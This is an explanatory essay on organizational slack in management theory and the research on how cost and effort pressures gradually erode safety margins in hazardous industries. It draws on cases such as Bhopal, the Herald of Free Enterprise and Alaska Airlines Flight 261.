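# Organizational slack in management science and the erosion of safety margins

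## What organizational slack is and how it is measured

Organizational slack is whatever a firm has beyond the minimum it needs to keep its members cooperating and its output steady. Examples include cash that nobody has earmarked, a maintenance crew with one more fitter than the work requires, and a delivery date with two spare weeks built in. Richard Cyert and James March gave the term its standard meaning in management science in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Management scholars still disagree about whether slack is a useful reserve or waste. Rationalist writers have since borrowed the word for a related but separate idea, freedom from binding constraints. In conventional economic theory, slack should be zero at equilibrium, but Suzuki (2013) observes in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* that even very successful firms hold some.

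That theoretical zero matters for safety because a firm that runs dangerous equipment keeps people, hours and spare parts that it needs only when something goes wrong. If competition removes whatever a firm does not strictly need, does it also remove what keeps the firm safe? The question applies to any hazardous business, and now to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The answer depends largely on what "strictly need" means and whose needs count.

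### The firm as a coalition

Cyert and March described the firm as a coalition of people with different aims, whereas earlier economists had mostly treated it as one person whose only aim was profit. The coalition's members include managers, workers, stockholders, suppliers, customers, tax collectors and regulatory agencies. Sigerstad (2004), in *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?*, traces the idea of a coalition to the management writer Chester Barnard, who in 1938 described an organization as a kind of trade in which members contribute labour, capital or custom and stay as long as what they get in return is worth it. As Pitelis (2007) stresses in *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, contracts never fully settle the conflicts between members, so the members keep renegotiating.

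Each member has a price for staying. The sum of those prices is what the firm must pay to hold the coalition together, and slack is what remains:

slack = total resources − payments needed to keep every member in

The payments can take forms other than wages or dividends. Cyert and March's examples of slack include prices lower than necessary, perks for executives, and departments that grow without bringing in revenue to match. They thought virtually every member gets some slack at one time or another.

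Slack stabilizes the firm without anyone planning it. Members' demands lag behind the firm's income, so in a run of good years the firm takes in more than its members ask for, and the surplus goes into bigger staffs, easier schedules and better pay. This uses up resources that would otherwise raise everyone's expectations. In bad years bargaining resumes and the extra payments shrink, which lets the firm absorb the loss and keep meeting existing expectations without giving anyone less than it takes to keep them. Cyert and March cautioned that the payments that grew in the good years are not necessarily the ones that shrink in the bad. In a coalition one would expect the cut to fall on whoever is least able to resist it, which may be a department that never had much to spare.

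Later writers doubted that slack is such an accident of timing. Some of those Sigerstad reviews argued that managers bargain for it deliberately to protect themselves against uncertainty, and a 1998 review by Dunk and Nouri reported that 80 percent of managers admit to building slack into their budgets. Sigerstad's own study of car manufacturers and their suppliers found that the richness of a firm's surroundings had little practical bearing on whether its slack grew or shrank, and that the firm's own past pattern was a far better predictor. The economist Edith Penrose had offered another explanation in 1959, that every firm has some unused capacity at any moment because machines and specialists come in whole units and people get quicker at their jobs. The delay in members' demands explains how slack can appear without anyone deciding on it, but is less useful for explaining why one firm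 keeps more than its neighbour. Habit and managers' choices seem to explain much of that difference.

Suppose a firm has resources of 100 this year and needs 92 to keep every member of its coalition from leaving. Its slack is 8. Of that, 3 is free cash and 5 has gone into extra staff and loose schedules, so the firm is spending 97. Now income drops to 95. The coalition still costs 92, so nobody has a reason to leave, but slack falls from 8 to 3. The firm first loses its 3 of free cash, then has to cut what it spends on extra staff and loose schedules from 5 to 3. Those cuts take time, because contracts have notice periods and work has to be rearranged. Until the savings arrive, the firm must find the 2 elsewhere, probably by borrowing.

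Managers choose the order, though. Those who worry about the bank might keep the 3 in cash and take the whole 5 out of staff and schedules. By Cyert and March's definition, the firm has the same slack of 3 either way. But the first plan leaves it with some spare staff time and no cash, while the second leaves it with cash and nobody free to deal with a surprise.

The minimum of 92 can also change. After several comfortable years, the staff may regard the loose schedule as part of the job, and Sigerstad raises the possibility that what was once an overpayment then becomes part of the minimum. If the minimum rises from 92 to 95 while resources stay at 100, slack falls from 8 to 5.

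### Three kinds of slack and the ratios that stand in for them

The free cash in the example is *unabsorbed slack*, spare resources that nobody has yet committed to a use and that managers can redeploy quickly. The extra staff and loose schedules are *absorbed slack*, spare resources that have become part of the firm's costs. Absorbed slack is slow to recover because moving employees or equipment to new work takes retraining or reconfiguration (Malen 2015, *Motivating and Enabling Firm Innovation Effort*). When the firm borrows its missing 2, it draws on *potential slack*, the resources it could raise from outside by taking on debt or selling shares. The scheme comes from Bourgeois (1981) and Bourgeois and Singh (1983), who ranked slack by how easily a firm can get at it. They used the terms "available" and "recoverable" for what Singh later called "unabsorbed" and "absorbed" slack.

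Researchers rarely have access to a firm's internal information, so they estimate each kind of slack from published accounts. Marlin (2014), in *Industry Influences On Organizational Slack*, computed eight common ratios for 353 US manufacturers in 2010. The ratios differed most between food manufacturers (20 firms) and electronics manufacturers (94 firms).

| Kind of slack | Ratio | Food, average | Electronics, average |
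|---|---|---|---|
| Unabsorbed | Current ratio: current assets ÷ current liabilities | 1.88 | 3.79 |
| Unabsorbed | Quick ratio: (current assets − inventories) ÷ current liabilities | 1.11 | 3.14 |
| Unabsorbed | Working capital: (current assets − current liabilities) ÷ sales | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Absorbed | Selling, general and administrative expenses ÷ sales | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Absorbed | Research and development ÷ sales | 0.01 | 0.11 |
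| Potential (lower means more slack) | Debt ÷ equity | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Potential (lower means more slack) | Debt ÷ sales | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Potential (lower means more slack) | Debt ÷ assets | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The electronics firms show more slack on every row, but they may not actually have more, because firms differ in how much they need. A company whose product may be obsolete next year could need all of that cash, while a maker of breakfast cereal might be comfortable with much less. Cyert and March defined slack as resources minus need, and these ratios measure only the resources. Bourgeois and Singh conceded that the "zero-slack" level is hard to establish for any real firm, and proposed tracking changes from year to year instead. Researchers have continued to use the ratios. *The Influence of Organizational Slack on Firm Performance Moderated by Managerial Ability*, by Naibaho and Hardiata,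 applied three of them (the current ratio, overhead to sales, and debt to equity) to 678 companies in Southeast Asia.

Each ratio also has its own problems. The current ratio counts inventory as readily available, whereas Suzuki lists excess inventory under absorbed slack. Overhead divided by sales rises when sales fall, so a firm in difficulty can appear to be adding slack. Malen also objects that this ratio doesn't separate spare people from spare equipment. A firm may have little debt because no bank will lend to it. Marlin counts research spending as slack, while Malen uses the same ratio to measure the innovation effort that slack is supposed to produce.

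Some slack doesn't appear in a company's own accounts. In Sigerstad's data, car manufacturers' inventories fell while their suppliers' inventories rose. Some of the stock had probably just moved to the suppliers, so looking only at the manufacturers would make the industry seem leaner than it was.

The bigger omission is slack that accountants do not count at all, and time is the clearest example. MIT Sloan Management Review's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* treats time as a slack resource and cites 3M, which decided in 1948 to let employees spend 15 percent of their paid hours on side projects, and Google, which raised the share to 20 percent. The accounts record those hours as wages, just as they would if employees spent them all meeting deadlines. Spare skill is just as hard to see, because an engineer who could take over a colleague's job in an emergency appears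 only as one salary. Attention, which is also missing from the balance sheet, may matter most for safety. According to a summary of Penrose that Sigerstad quotes, a firm whose managers are fully occupied with running the existing operation is unlikely to notice new threats, or to be able to respond to those it does notice.

The evidence suggests that the different forms of slack do not rise and fall together, so a cash ratio is a poor guide to the rest. Sharfman, in a 1985 study that Sigerstad cites, found that excess working capital, excess inventory and excess capacity were not positively correlated. The forms also seem to affect firms differently. Gruener and Raastad, in *Financial Slack and Firm Performance During an Economic Downturn*, found that German firms did better in the crisis if they had entered it with low debt or high absorbed slack, while a high current ratio made no significant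 difference. Their study covered only one country and one downturn, and it measured business performance, not safety. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about inferring from a firm's cash holdings that it is well cushioned.

### Slack, buffer, redundancy and safety margin

Slack is easy to confuse with several related terms. A *buffer* is a stock of time, money, people or capacity that absorbs a shock before it disrupts the work. *Redundancy* means having a second component or person able to do the job if the first fails. A *safety margin* is the distance between how people normally run a system and the point where they lose control of it.

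If a chemical plant's reactor runs at 150 degrees and goes out of control at 190, the 40 degrees in between are the safety margin. A second cooling pump is redundancy, and a day's supply of feedstock in a tank is a buffer against a late delivery. The owner's uncommitted cash is slack, and so is an operator's free hour in each shift. The owner can turn slack into margin by paying for better cooling, or by running the reactor more gently and selling less, but doesn't have to. A rich company can run its reactor at 185 degrees, while a nearly bankrupt one may stay at 150 out of habit or because an inspector insists.

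Whether the second pump counts as slack depends on the definition. Nohria and Gulati, whose wording Malen adopts, measure slack against the minimum necessary to produce a given level of output. On most days the plant makes just as much product with one pump, so by that standard the spare is slack. For Cyert and March, it depends on the coalition, which includes regulators. If they would close the plant for lacking a second pump, the pump is part of the 92 and is not slack. The same safety equipment can therefore be a tempting thing to cut in one firm and a fixed cost in another, depending on who can insist on it.

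Construction researchers use "slack" more broadly. In *Slack in Construction*, Formoso, Tommelein and colleagues (2021) say it covers a wider range of strategies for coping with complexity than buffers do, and overlaps with redundancy, robustness, flexibility and resilience. Fireman, Saurin and colleagues (2023), in *Slack in production planning and control*, add that the usual discussion of buffers (inventory, time, capacity) leaves out human agency. This criticism is fair, because a spare crew, unlike a tank of feedstock, is useful only if somebody notices the trouble and sends the crew to the right place.

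A firm may also have slack that does not reach the people who need it. In *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (1985), Antle and Eppen modelled a firm whose members have different information and different aims. The firm's best policy is to require projects to return more than its cost of capital. In some circumstances this policy leaves worthwhile projects short of money, and in others it creates slack by giving projects more than they need. A safety team can therefore be underfunded in a company that has plenty of money.

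This problem is most serious for time, because a firm can convert money into time only slowly. The firm that responded to its bad year by keeping 3 in cash and cutting its spare staff can hire another operator, but the new operator will need months to learn the plant, and a fault in the cooling system may need attention before then.

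## Slack as useful reserve, slack as waste, and the search for a best amount

A firm that keeps a spare operator through a bad year pays a full wage for help it may never need. Some management scholars regard that wage as insurance, and others as a sign that nobody is watching costs. A third group has tried to find the amount of slack at which the harm starts to outweigh the good. Nearly all their evidence concerns innovation or profit. How useful it is for questions of safety depends on how slack produces its effects and whether it would produce the same ones in a hazardous plant.

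### The case for slack

Cyert and March thought that slack reduces conflict inside a firm. For example, the sales staff may want to promise every customer quick delivery of any model, while the production staff want long runs of one model because each changeover takes half a day. If the warehouse holds a month of finished goods, both can have their way and nobody has to choose between them. Without the stock, a senior manager has to settle a dispute over every rush order. Production and maintenance have similar disputes, and a spare week in the schedule lets the maintenance crew open up a pump without making the plant miss its monthly target. But slack doesn't resolve the underlying conflict, which returns when the slack runs out, and that is likely to happen when the firm is already in trouble.

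The sociologist James Thompson was more interested in shocks from outside. In *Organizations in Action* (1967) he argued that a firm's central technical process, its "technical core", works best when supplies arrive and products leave at a steady rate. Supply and demand are rarely that steady, so firms put buffers on both sides of the core. If a chemical plant had no tank of feedstock, its operators would have to shut down and restart the reactor whenever a delivery was late, and in many plants shutdowns and restarts are among the more dangerous operations. Thompson recognized that buffers cost money, and that firms therefore also try to forecast demand, even it out, and ration their output when everything else fails.

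Jay Galbraith, an organization theorist, treated slack as a substitute for information. In *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973), he argued that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people have to exchange while they do it. For example, ten teams might each build one part of a machine on a schedule with no spare time. If each team has a 30 percent chance of finishing late, and every delay forces the others to replan, the managers can expect three rounds of replanning. If each team has two weeks of leeway, only longer delays force the others to replan. If the chance of such a delay is 5 percent per team, the expected number of rounds falls to 0.5, but the customer waits longer for the machine.

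Galbraith wrote that a firm can also cope with uncertainty by buying better information systems, putting people from different departments in direct contact, or reorganizing into self-contained units that depend less on one another. He argued that firms that do none of these things get slack anyway, in the form of missed deadlines and overrun budgets. If he was right, a firm that faces real uncertainty will have some slack and can choose only its form.

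### Search that a problem prompts and search that slack pays for

The fourth benefit of slack is that it provides resources for experiments. Cyert and March used the term "problemistic search" for an ordinary kind of search that begins when performance falls below a target. A factory that aims for 2 percent defective parts and gets 4 percent will look for the cause. It will probably search near where the trouble appeared and consider fixes similar to its current practice, and it will stop when the rate is back at 2 percent.

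*Slack search*, which Daniel Levinthal and March modelled in 1981, needs no such trigger. The firm is meeting its targets, so people can spend spare time and money on ideas that no immediate problem would justify. *Slack Time and Innovation* (Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues, 2018) explains that slack relaxes the usual controls on a firm's key resources and makes failure less damaging, both for the firm and for the manager who backed the idea. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, 3M credits its 15 percent rule with the Post-it Note and Google credits its 20 percent rule with Gmail, but few companies have kept up such programmes for long. These examples are weak evidence, since firms don't publicize the side projects that came to nothing.

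Henrich Greve's 2003 study of shipbuilders found that firms were more likely to spend on innovation when their performance fell short of managers' hopes. Lewis (2013) points out in *A Review and Analysis of the Effects of Financial Slack* that slack is therefore most plentiful when managers feel least need to search for alternatives, after good years.

The distinction probably matters more for safety than for innovation. A hazard that has not yet hurt anyone does not push any figure below its target, so problemistic search will miss it until something goes wrong. A firm can partly solve this by setting targets for warning signs, such as the number of overdue inspections, but only for hazards it already knows to count. Slack search could find the others, but people choose what to explore out of curiosity, and an engineer with spare time may prefer sketching a new product to rechecking the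 sizing of a relief valve.

Spare time is also hard to keep. For *Informal Slack in Organisations*, McDonald (2012) conducted about 30 interviews at six British companies that saw themselves as competing through innovation or learning. She asked about innovation without mentioning slack, and ended by asking what people would do first to encourage innovation if they were all-powerful. By far the most common answer was time, and many wanted time with no specific output attached. One of the companies, a distiller, had appointed a full-time Innovation Manager, who was still trying to get rid of duties from his old job one year later and again two years later. The sample is small, but it is plausible that daily work crowds out exploratory work because only daily work has deadlines.

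Deschaintre and Bernier-Khedache (2024) present industrial cases in which managers defend slack, arguing for more staff than a cost-cutter would keep because of the functions the extra people perform.

### The case against slack

In 1966, the economist Harvey Leibenstein argued that when competition is weak, firms get less than they could out of the people and machines they already have. He called this shortfall X-inefficiency. He thought it caused far larger losses than monopoly prices, which lead customers to buy too little. Other economists had concentrated on the loss from monopoly prices and estimated it to be a tiny fraction of national income.

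Leibenstein's explanation starts with the employment contract, which can't specify how hard or how carefully someone will work, so people set much of their own pace. Extra effort is unpleasant, and so is pressing colleagues for it. In a firm sheltered from competition, an easy pace has no bad consequences, so everyone settles into it. When a rival appears or profits collapse, people quickly find savings that had been available all along. One of his examples was two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For years labour productivity at one was nearly double that at the other, until new managers took over the weaker refinery and improved it greatly with the same workforce.

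Cyert and March regarded the same savings as a cushion. The disagreement is about what the firm got from those resources in the good years. The firm benefited if the easy pace gave people time to notice a leaking seal, but not if they spent the time on longer lunches. Productivity figures alone can't show how they used the time.

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, blamed managers' incentives. He defined *free cash flow* as the cash left over once a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs, with future returns discounted at the firm's cost of capital. Shareholders would be better off if the firm paid this money out, but managers would rather keep it. A bigger firm gives them more power, their pay tends to rise with sales, and a firm that rewards middle managers with promotions needs new posts to promote them into. Cash in hand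 also lets them start projects without going to investors, who would scrutinize the plans. The money therefore ends up in projects that return less than they cost, or in plain inefficiency. Economists call the losses owners bear when managers use the firm's resources for their own ends *agency costs*.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, consumption then fell, and the industry had more refineries and reserves than it needed. But profits were still high, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring, although the estimates Jensen cites suggest that what the industry found was worth between less than 60 cents and 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought companies in businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker.

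Jensen's remedy was debt. Managers can promise higher dividends and later cut them, but lenders can take a firm to bankruptcy court if it misses a payment. If the firm borrows heavily and gives the proceeds to shareholders, its managers have to pay interest every year, and they drop weak projects to find the money. Jensen accepted that debt also has costs, including the cost of bankruptcy, and that the best level is where the cost of further borrowing just offsets the gain. He thought the argument mattered less for fast-growing firms with very profitable projects and no free cash, since they have to keep going back to investors anyway.

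The argument remains influential among financial economists. DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner (2025), in *Agency cost of free cash flow, capital allocation, and payouts*, credit it with radically changing how their field understands the money firms return to shareholders.

In principle, Jensen's definition of free cash flow protects a worthwhile safety buffer. If a second cooling pump prevents losses greater than its price, it is a good project, and the cash set aside for it doesn't count as free. But this comparison is hard to make, because nobody knows the chance of a rare accident with much precision, and harm to the neighbours may never reach the shareholders' accounts. Managers may therefore be unable to prove that a sensible reserve is sensible, and owners will have trouble proving that a so-called safety reserve only serves a manager's wish for a bigger department.

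Lean production, the manufacturing system Toyota developed after the Second World War, adds a different objection, that stock hides defects. Suppose one machine shapes parts and the next assembles them, using 100 a day, with 500 parts waiting in between. On Monday the first machine slips out of alignment. Its bad parts join the back of the queue and don't reach assembly until the following Monday. By then there are 500 bad parts, and nobody remembers what changed. With only one part waiting between the machines, the fault shows up at assembly within minutes and the line stops. Stopping is expensive, which gives everyone a reason to remove the cause. Managers can then reduce the stock further to expose the next problem.

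This objection applies to safety equipment. If a second cooling pump starts automatically whenever the first one fails, the plant can run for months with a failing pump without anyone noticing. The spare makes each failure less harmful but also less likely to be investigated.

Lean plants still have some slack. Toyota took slack out of its stock but kept some in people's time. Any worker can call for help and stop the line, and a team leader who isn't tied to one workstation comes to deal with the problem. Toyota's method of exposing problems also relies on failures being frequent, small and easy to recover from. Stopping a car line for five minutes reduces output by a few cars, but removing a reactor's spare pump to find out how reliable the first one is would be reckless.

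### The inverted U

By the 1990s both sides had plausible mechanisms and some supporting evidence. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, proposed that each side was right over a different range of slack. More slack raises innovation by letting people try more things, but it also lowers innovation by making managers less disciplined about which projects they support and which they stop. The first effect dominates when there is very little slack, because adding some lets people risk time on ideas that may fail, and the second dominates when there is a lot, because weak projects survive. Innovation should therefore rise with slack to a peak and then fall, like an upside-down U.

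They tested this by surveying 264 departments of two multinational corporations. To measure slack, they asked how badly a department's output would suffer if it lost a tenth of its people's time or a tenth of its budget. A department that could easily absorb the loss had a lot of slack. Unlike a cash ratio, this measure takes account of what the department needs. But it depends on managers being candid, and a manager who fears a budget cut has reason to exaggerate the harm. The survey data fitted the predicted curve. In a second article on the same departments, *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?*, Nohria and Gulati (1997) concluded that managers should ask how much slack is best instead of whether it is good or bad.

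Researchers usually look for such a curve by fitting an equation with a squared term:

innovation = a + b × slack − c × slack²

If b and c are both positive, the curve peaks where slack equals b ÷ 2c. With b = 6 and c = 0.5, for example, the peak is at 6. But if nearly all the departments have slack scores between 1 and 5, the equation will still produce that peak, even though most of the data show only a rise that gradually flattens. Any evidence that innovation falls beyond the peak must then come from the few departments that scored higher.

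Lewis, drawing on a 2006 study by Herold and colleagues, reports that the evidence that innovation actually falls when slack is high rests on a small number of outlying observations. This seems to be a real weakness of the research. It remains unclear whether a lot of slack harms innovation or merely stops helping it. The difference matters to a firm deciding whether to cut a reserve, because cutting saves money either way but improves innovation only if the extra slack was doing harm.

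Lewis also complains that the curve gives managers little to act on. It implies that a firm should hold about as much slack as similar firms do. That ignores differences such as a firm having just doubled its research programme, and managers often don't know how much slack their competitors hold. He suggests measuring spare cash as a proportion of research spending.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, used accounts from all publicly traded US firms between 1993 and 2011 and found a similar relationship, which held even in downturns. But they measured innovation by research and development spending, which is a poor choice for this question. Jensen complained that the oil companies spent too much on exploration, so research spending can't show whether a firm is innovating or wasting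 cash. Chiu and Liaw (2009), in *Organizational slack*, studied the performance of 529 high-technology companies in Taiwan from 1997 to 2005 and found an upright U-shaped relationship, with firms doing better at either extreme of slack in certain circumstances. They concluded that the relationship varies with a firm's strategy and the type of slack.

A single best amount of slack for all firms therefore looks unlikely. In *Reducing slack*, Love and Nohria (2005) studied downsizing at large industrial firms between 1977 and 1993 and argued that whether job cuts improve performance depends on conditions, above all how much slack the firm had to begin with.

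### Evidence on profit and on spare time

The broadest evidence on slack and profit comes from *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues, 2004), a meta-analysis that pooled 80 samples from 66 earlier studies, with 54,249 observations in all. Unabsorbed, absorbed and potential slack were all associated with better financial performance. The link was stronger for potential slack in studies that compared firms with others in their own industry, as one might expect, since typical debt levels differ so much between industries.

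The link between slack and profit counts against the view that slack is mostly waste, but it doesn't establish that slack causes profit. Profitable firms accumulate cash and can borrow easily, so profit could instead cause slack. Daniel and colleagues expected a stronger link in studies that used an earlier year's slack, since resources take time to produce results. They didn't find one for absorbed or potential slack, so the direction of cause remains unsettled.

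Later work has looked at what firms do with their slack. In *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*, Carnes, Xu and colleagues developed and tested a model in which slack affects performance through a firm's competitive moves. This would help explain why results vary so much, since two firms with the same cash can use it very differently.

The value of slack also depends on a firm's market. In *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments*, Bradley, Shepherd and Wiklund followed 951 new manufacturing firms for nine years and found that spare cash did most for profit in markets that were both hostile and stable, with little growth and little change. One might expect it to be more useful in fast-changing markets, where there are more opportunities to seize. Their explanation is that hostile, stable markets offer few openings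 and attract few outside investors, so a young firm has to create its own opportunities with its own money.

All these studies compare firms that differ in many ways besides slack. Agrawal and colleagues instead used college holidays, a source of spare time that no manager had chosen to grant. They collected data on 165,410 projects launched on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter between April 2009 and April 2015, along with the term dates of the top 200 US colleges. They compared weeks when a college within five miles of a city was on break with weeks when none was, controlling for lasting differences between cities and for anything that affected all cities in the same week.

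College breaks added 0.024 projects per city per week. The researchers report this as an increase of about 45 percent over the overall average of 0.052. That percentage overstates the effect in the cities concerned, because the average covers more than 10,000 cities, most of them with no top college nearby. Cities with a college on break launched about 0.40 projects a week, so their increase was only about 6 percent.

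There is nevertheless good evidence that free time caused the increase. Breaks at leading engineering schools coincided with more technology projects but no increase in art projects, and breaks at art and design schools showed the reverse pattern. Snow closures, which nobody can plan for, also raised the number of projects.

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a project's value is the quality of the idea multiplied by the effort that goes into it, and people give up less by putting in effort when they have nothing else they must do. Free time should therefore lead people to pursue weaker ideas they would otherwise have dropped and to put more work into good ones. Consistent with this, when the researchers sorted projects into 15 bands by the money they raised, breaks brought more projects in the lowest band, fewer in the next five, and more in the higher bands. Projects from break weeks also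 involved larger teams with more varied skills, presumably because people were free at the same time.

The optimists and the pessimists had both described real effects, and both effects occurred in the same weeks. Kickstarter later tightened its posting rules for two categories of project, and the share of high-value and team projects launched during breaks then rose in those categories relative to the others. This suggests that the falling side of Nohria and Gulati's curve isn't inevitable. They assumed that discipline weakens as slack grows, but an organization can give people free time and still screen what they produce.

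### Whether safety follows the same curve

None of these researchers measured accidents, and there are good reasons to think the curve for safety would be different. One is that the benefit of a safety buffer rarely shows up in the data. Suppose a spare crew costs a plant $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a major accident from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000. If an accident would cost the firm $500 million, the crew saves it an average of $2 million a year, twice what the crew costs. Now suppose a researcher follows ten plants without such a crew for ten years. The chance that none of them has an accident is about 60 percent. If the plants with crews have none either, the crews will look like pure waste.

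Managers face a harder version of the same problem, because each of them sees only one plant. A manager who cuts the crew has about a 95 percent chance of getting through the next ten years without an accident, and will have saved $10 million. Feedback is much better for innovation, because a firm will see fewer new products within a few years if it underfunds its laboratories, and higher bills if it overfunds them.

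Profit also leaves out harm to other people. If the same accident would cost the neighbours another $1.5 billion that the firm never has to pay, the crew is worth $8 million a year to the firm and its neighbours combined, but still only $2 million to the firm. The amount of slack that maximizes profit would then be too low for safety, even if the managers had perfect information.

The two mechanisms behind the inverted U may also work differently for safety than for innovation. Weaker discipline is presumably bad for both. But a general surplus of money might fund experiments with new processes that nobody fully understands yet, which could make a plant both more innovative and more dangerous. Slack committed to a particular protective use, such as a trained crew, could keep improving safety long after extra money had stopped improving innovation. The best amount of slack for safety could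 therefore be higher or lower than the best amount for innovation, depending on the form the slack takes and who controls it.

The finding that spare time produces more very good and very bad projects is good news for innovation, because a failed project usually loses no more than was put into it, while a successful one can pay for many failures. The same finding would be a reason for caution in a hazardous plant. The best result of an experiment on a running reactor might be a few percent more output, and the worst is an explosion. Operators with spare time may do a lot of good by looking for faults, but a plant would want a second person to check their ideas before anyone tried them on the equipment.

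## How safety researchers think pressure wears down margins

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for several decades at Risø National Laboratory, believed that major accidents usually follow a long period in which ordinary people, doing their jobs reasonably well, gradually use up the safety margin. His 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, proposed a model of how pressure to save money and effort causes this. Much of the later research starts from his model.

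### Three boundaries and two slopes

Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as an area on a map, and the way people currently do it as a point on that map. Three boundaries enclose the area. If the point crosses the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the firm can afford. If it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload, people can't or won't keep up. If it crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, they may lose control of the process and have an accident. The distance from the point to this last boundary is the safety margin.

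The point keeps moving because no set of instructions covers every situation, and people have to work out many details for themselves. Rasmussen compared their small experiments to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Cheaper methods are more likely to last because managers reward them, and easier ones because workers prefer them. He called these influences the cost gradient and the effort gradient. They push the point away from economic failure and overwork, and so toward the boundary of acceptable performance.

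The chemical plant in the earlier example runs its reactor at 150 degrees, and the reactor goes out of control at 190. Suppose it makes slightly more product when it runs hotter, and each month one shift tries a temperature 2 degrees higher or lower, with equal chances. The plant keeps every increase, because output rises and nothing bad happens, but it keeps only half the decreases, because somebody often asks why output has fallen. The temperature then rises by half a degree a month on average, and the 40-degree margin is gone in about seven years, though nobody at the plant decided to remove it.

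Safety campaigns push against the pressure to cut cost and effort. Rasmussen called this a counter gradient, and he thought it could hold the margin only while the campaign continued, because the pressure never stops. A firm that campaigns hard for a year after an accident and then stops should expect its margin to start shrinking again.

In this picture, slack is distance from the other two boundaries. It doesn't guarantee a wide safety margin, because managers can keep demanding savings even when the firm is in no danger of failing.

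### Why nobody notices that a defence has gone

Hazardous plants usually have several layers of protection, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. As Rasmussen pointed out, the loss of one layer has no visible effect, so nobody learns that the margin has shrunk. A spare cooling pump has the same weakness, because the first pump can fail without anyone noticing.

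Suppose a reactor overheats ten times a year and has three independent protections, each of which fails once in every 100 attempts. With all three in place, the plant can expect an accident about once in 100,000 years. If the staff disconnect one protection because it keeps giving false alarms, the figure becomes once in 1,000 years. If they also stop maintaining another, it becomes once in ten years. The danger is now 10,000 times greater, yet the plant still has a 60 percent chance of getting through the next five years without an accident. Each step also saved money or trouble immediately.

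Something like this happened at Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. The plant had many layers of defence. According to the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), economic pressure led its operators to turn some of them off, including the refrigeration.

One of Rasmussen's examples was the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise. In March 1987 it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions in several departments and companies. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and passenger managers let too many people aboard, all of which made the ship less stable. Operations managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the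 one at Calais, so the crew had to change their docking procedure. The managers also put the crew under time pressure, and the crew fell into unsafe habits.

Each of these people was trying to do one part of the job economically, and none could easily see what the others had done. A few overweight trucks matter little on a stable ship that sails with its doors shut. So the amount of margin one department can safely use depends on how much the others have already used, which it probably doesn't know.

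Rasmussen also concluded that if somebody had prevented the immediate error in such a case, another would very likely have caused the accident later. This is harder to accept, because captains at the ferry company had asked for bridge lights to show whether the doors were shut, and such lights might have prevented this kind of sinking altogether.

He also doubted that outsiders would always stop the process. In his analysis of tanker and ferry accidents, competition in the depressed shipping market of the 1980s neutralized the insurers and national authorities that might have restrained shipowners.

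### Drift in small steps

Sidney Dekker, who studies human error in aviation, called this process "drift into failure" in *Why we need new accident models* (2004). His example was an Alaska Airlines MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A screw and nut in the tail adjusted the angle of the horizontal stabilizer. The nut's thread wore out, the mechanism broke, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Regular greasing prevents such wear, but the airline had greased the parts less and less often over the years.

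| Date | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s, manufacturer's advice for an earlier model | 300 to 350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 |

Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines shaped these intervals, and each extension made sense to the people who agreed to it. The airline also extended the interval between wear measurements from 2,500 hours to about 9,550, although the manufacturer had recommended 3,600. At the last measurement, in 1997, the wear was exactly at the permitted limit. Another check showed less wear, and the plane went back into service with the same parts. The measurements did not have to be recorded, so nobody could see how fast the margin was shrinking.

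Longer intervals aren't always a sign of drift, because manufacturers tend to be cautious with a new design, and experience may show that a part needs less attention than they thought. In this case, the screw recovered from the sea floor showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the last scheduled date, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. A missed job was partly to blame, as well as the schedule. But the old schedule left more room for error, since with greasing every 350 hours, one missed job would have left the part 700 hours without fresh grease.

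Dekker attributes the drift to the same lopsided feedback that makes a spare crew look like waste. The airline sees the saving at once, and every safe landing seems to confirm that the change was harmless. He also doubts that incident reports would reveal such changes. In 1985 a mechanic might have reported a wear check that was thousands of hours late, but by 1996 the official schedule allowed the same delay, so a mechanic would have had no reason to report it.

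*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes how an organization's idea of the limit can move. Nobody knows exactly where control will be lost, so people settle on a cautious line short of that point, which the paper calls the marginal boundary. Sometimes they cross this line, by accident or to test it, and nothing happens. After enough uneventful crossings, they start to treat operating beyond it as normal and draw a new line further out. A well-publicized accident usually brings the line back in, but during long quiet periods it gradually moves outward.

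Morrison and Wears turned these ideas into a computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*. They combined the pressures of cost and workload and let the economic boundary move too. Once a firm has managed on a smaller budget without an accident, its managers come to expect that budget and look for further savings. In the coalition example, by contrast, the staff came to regard the loose schedule as part of the job. Each round of savings therefore adds to the pressure for the next, and each uneventful crossing weakens the resistance. The simulated organizations behaved much as Rasmussen had described and ended up operating at very high risk.

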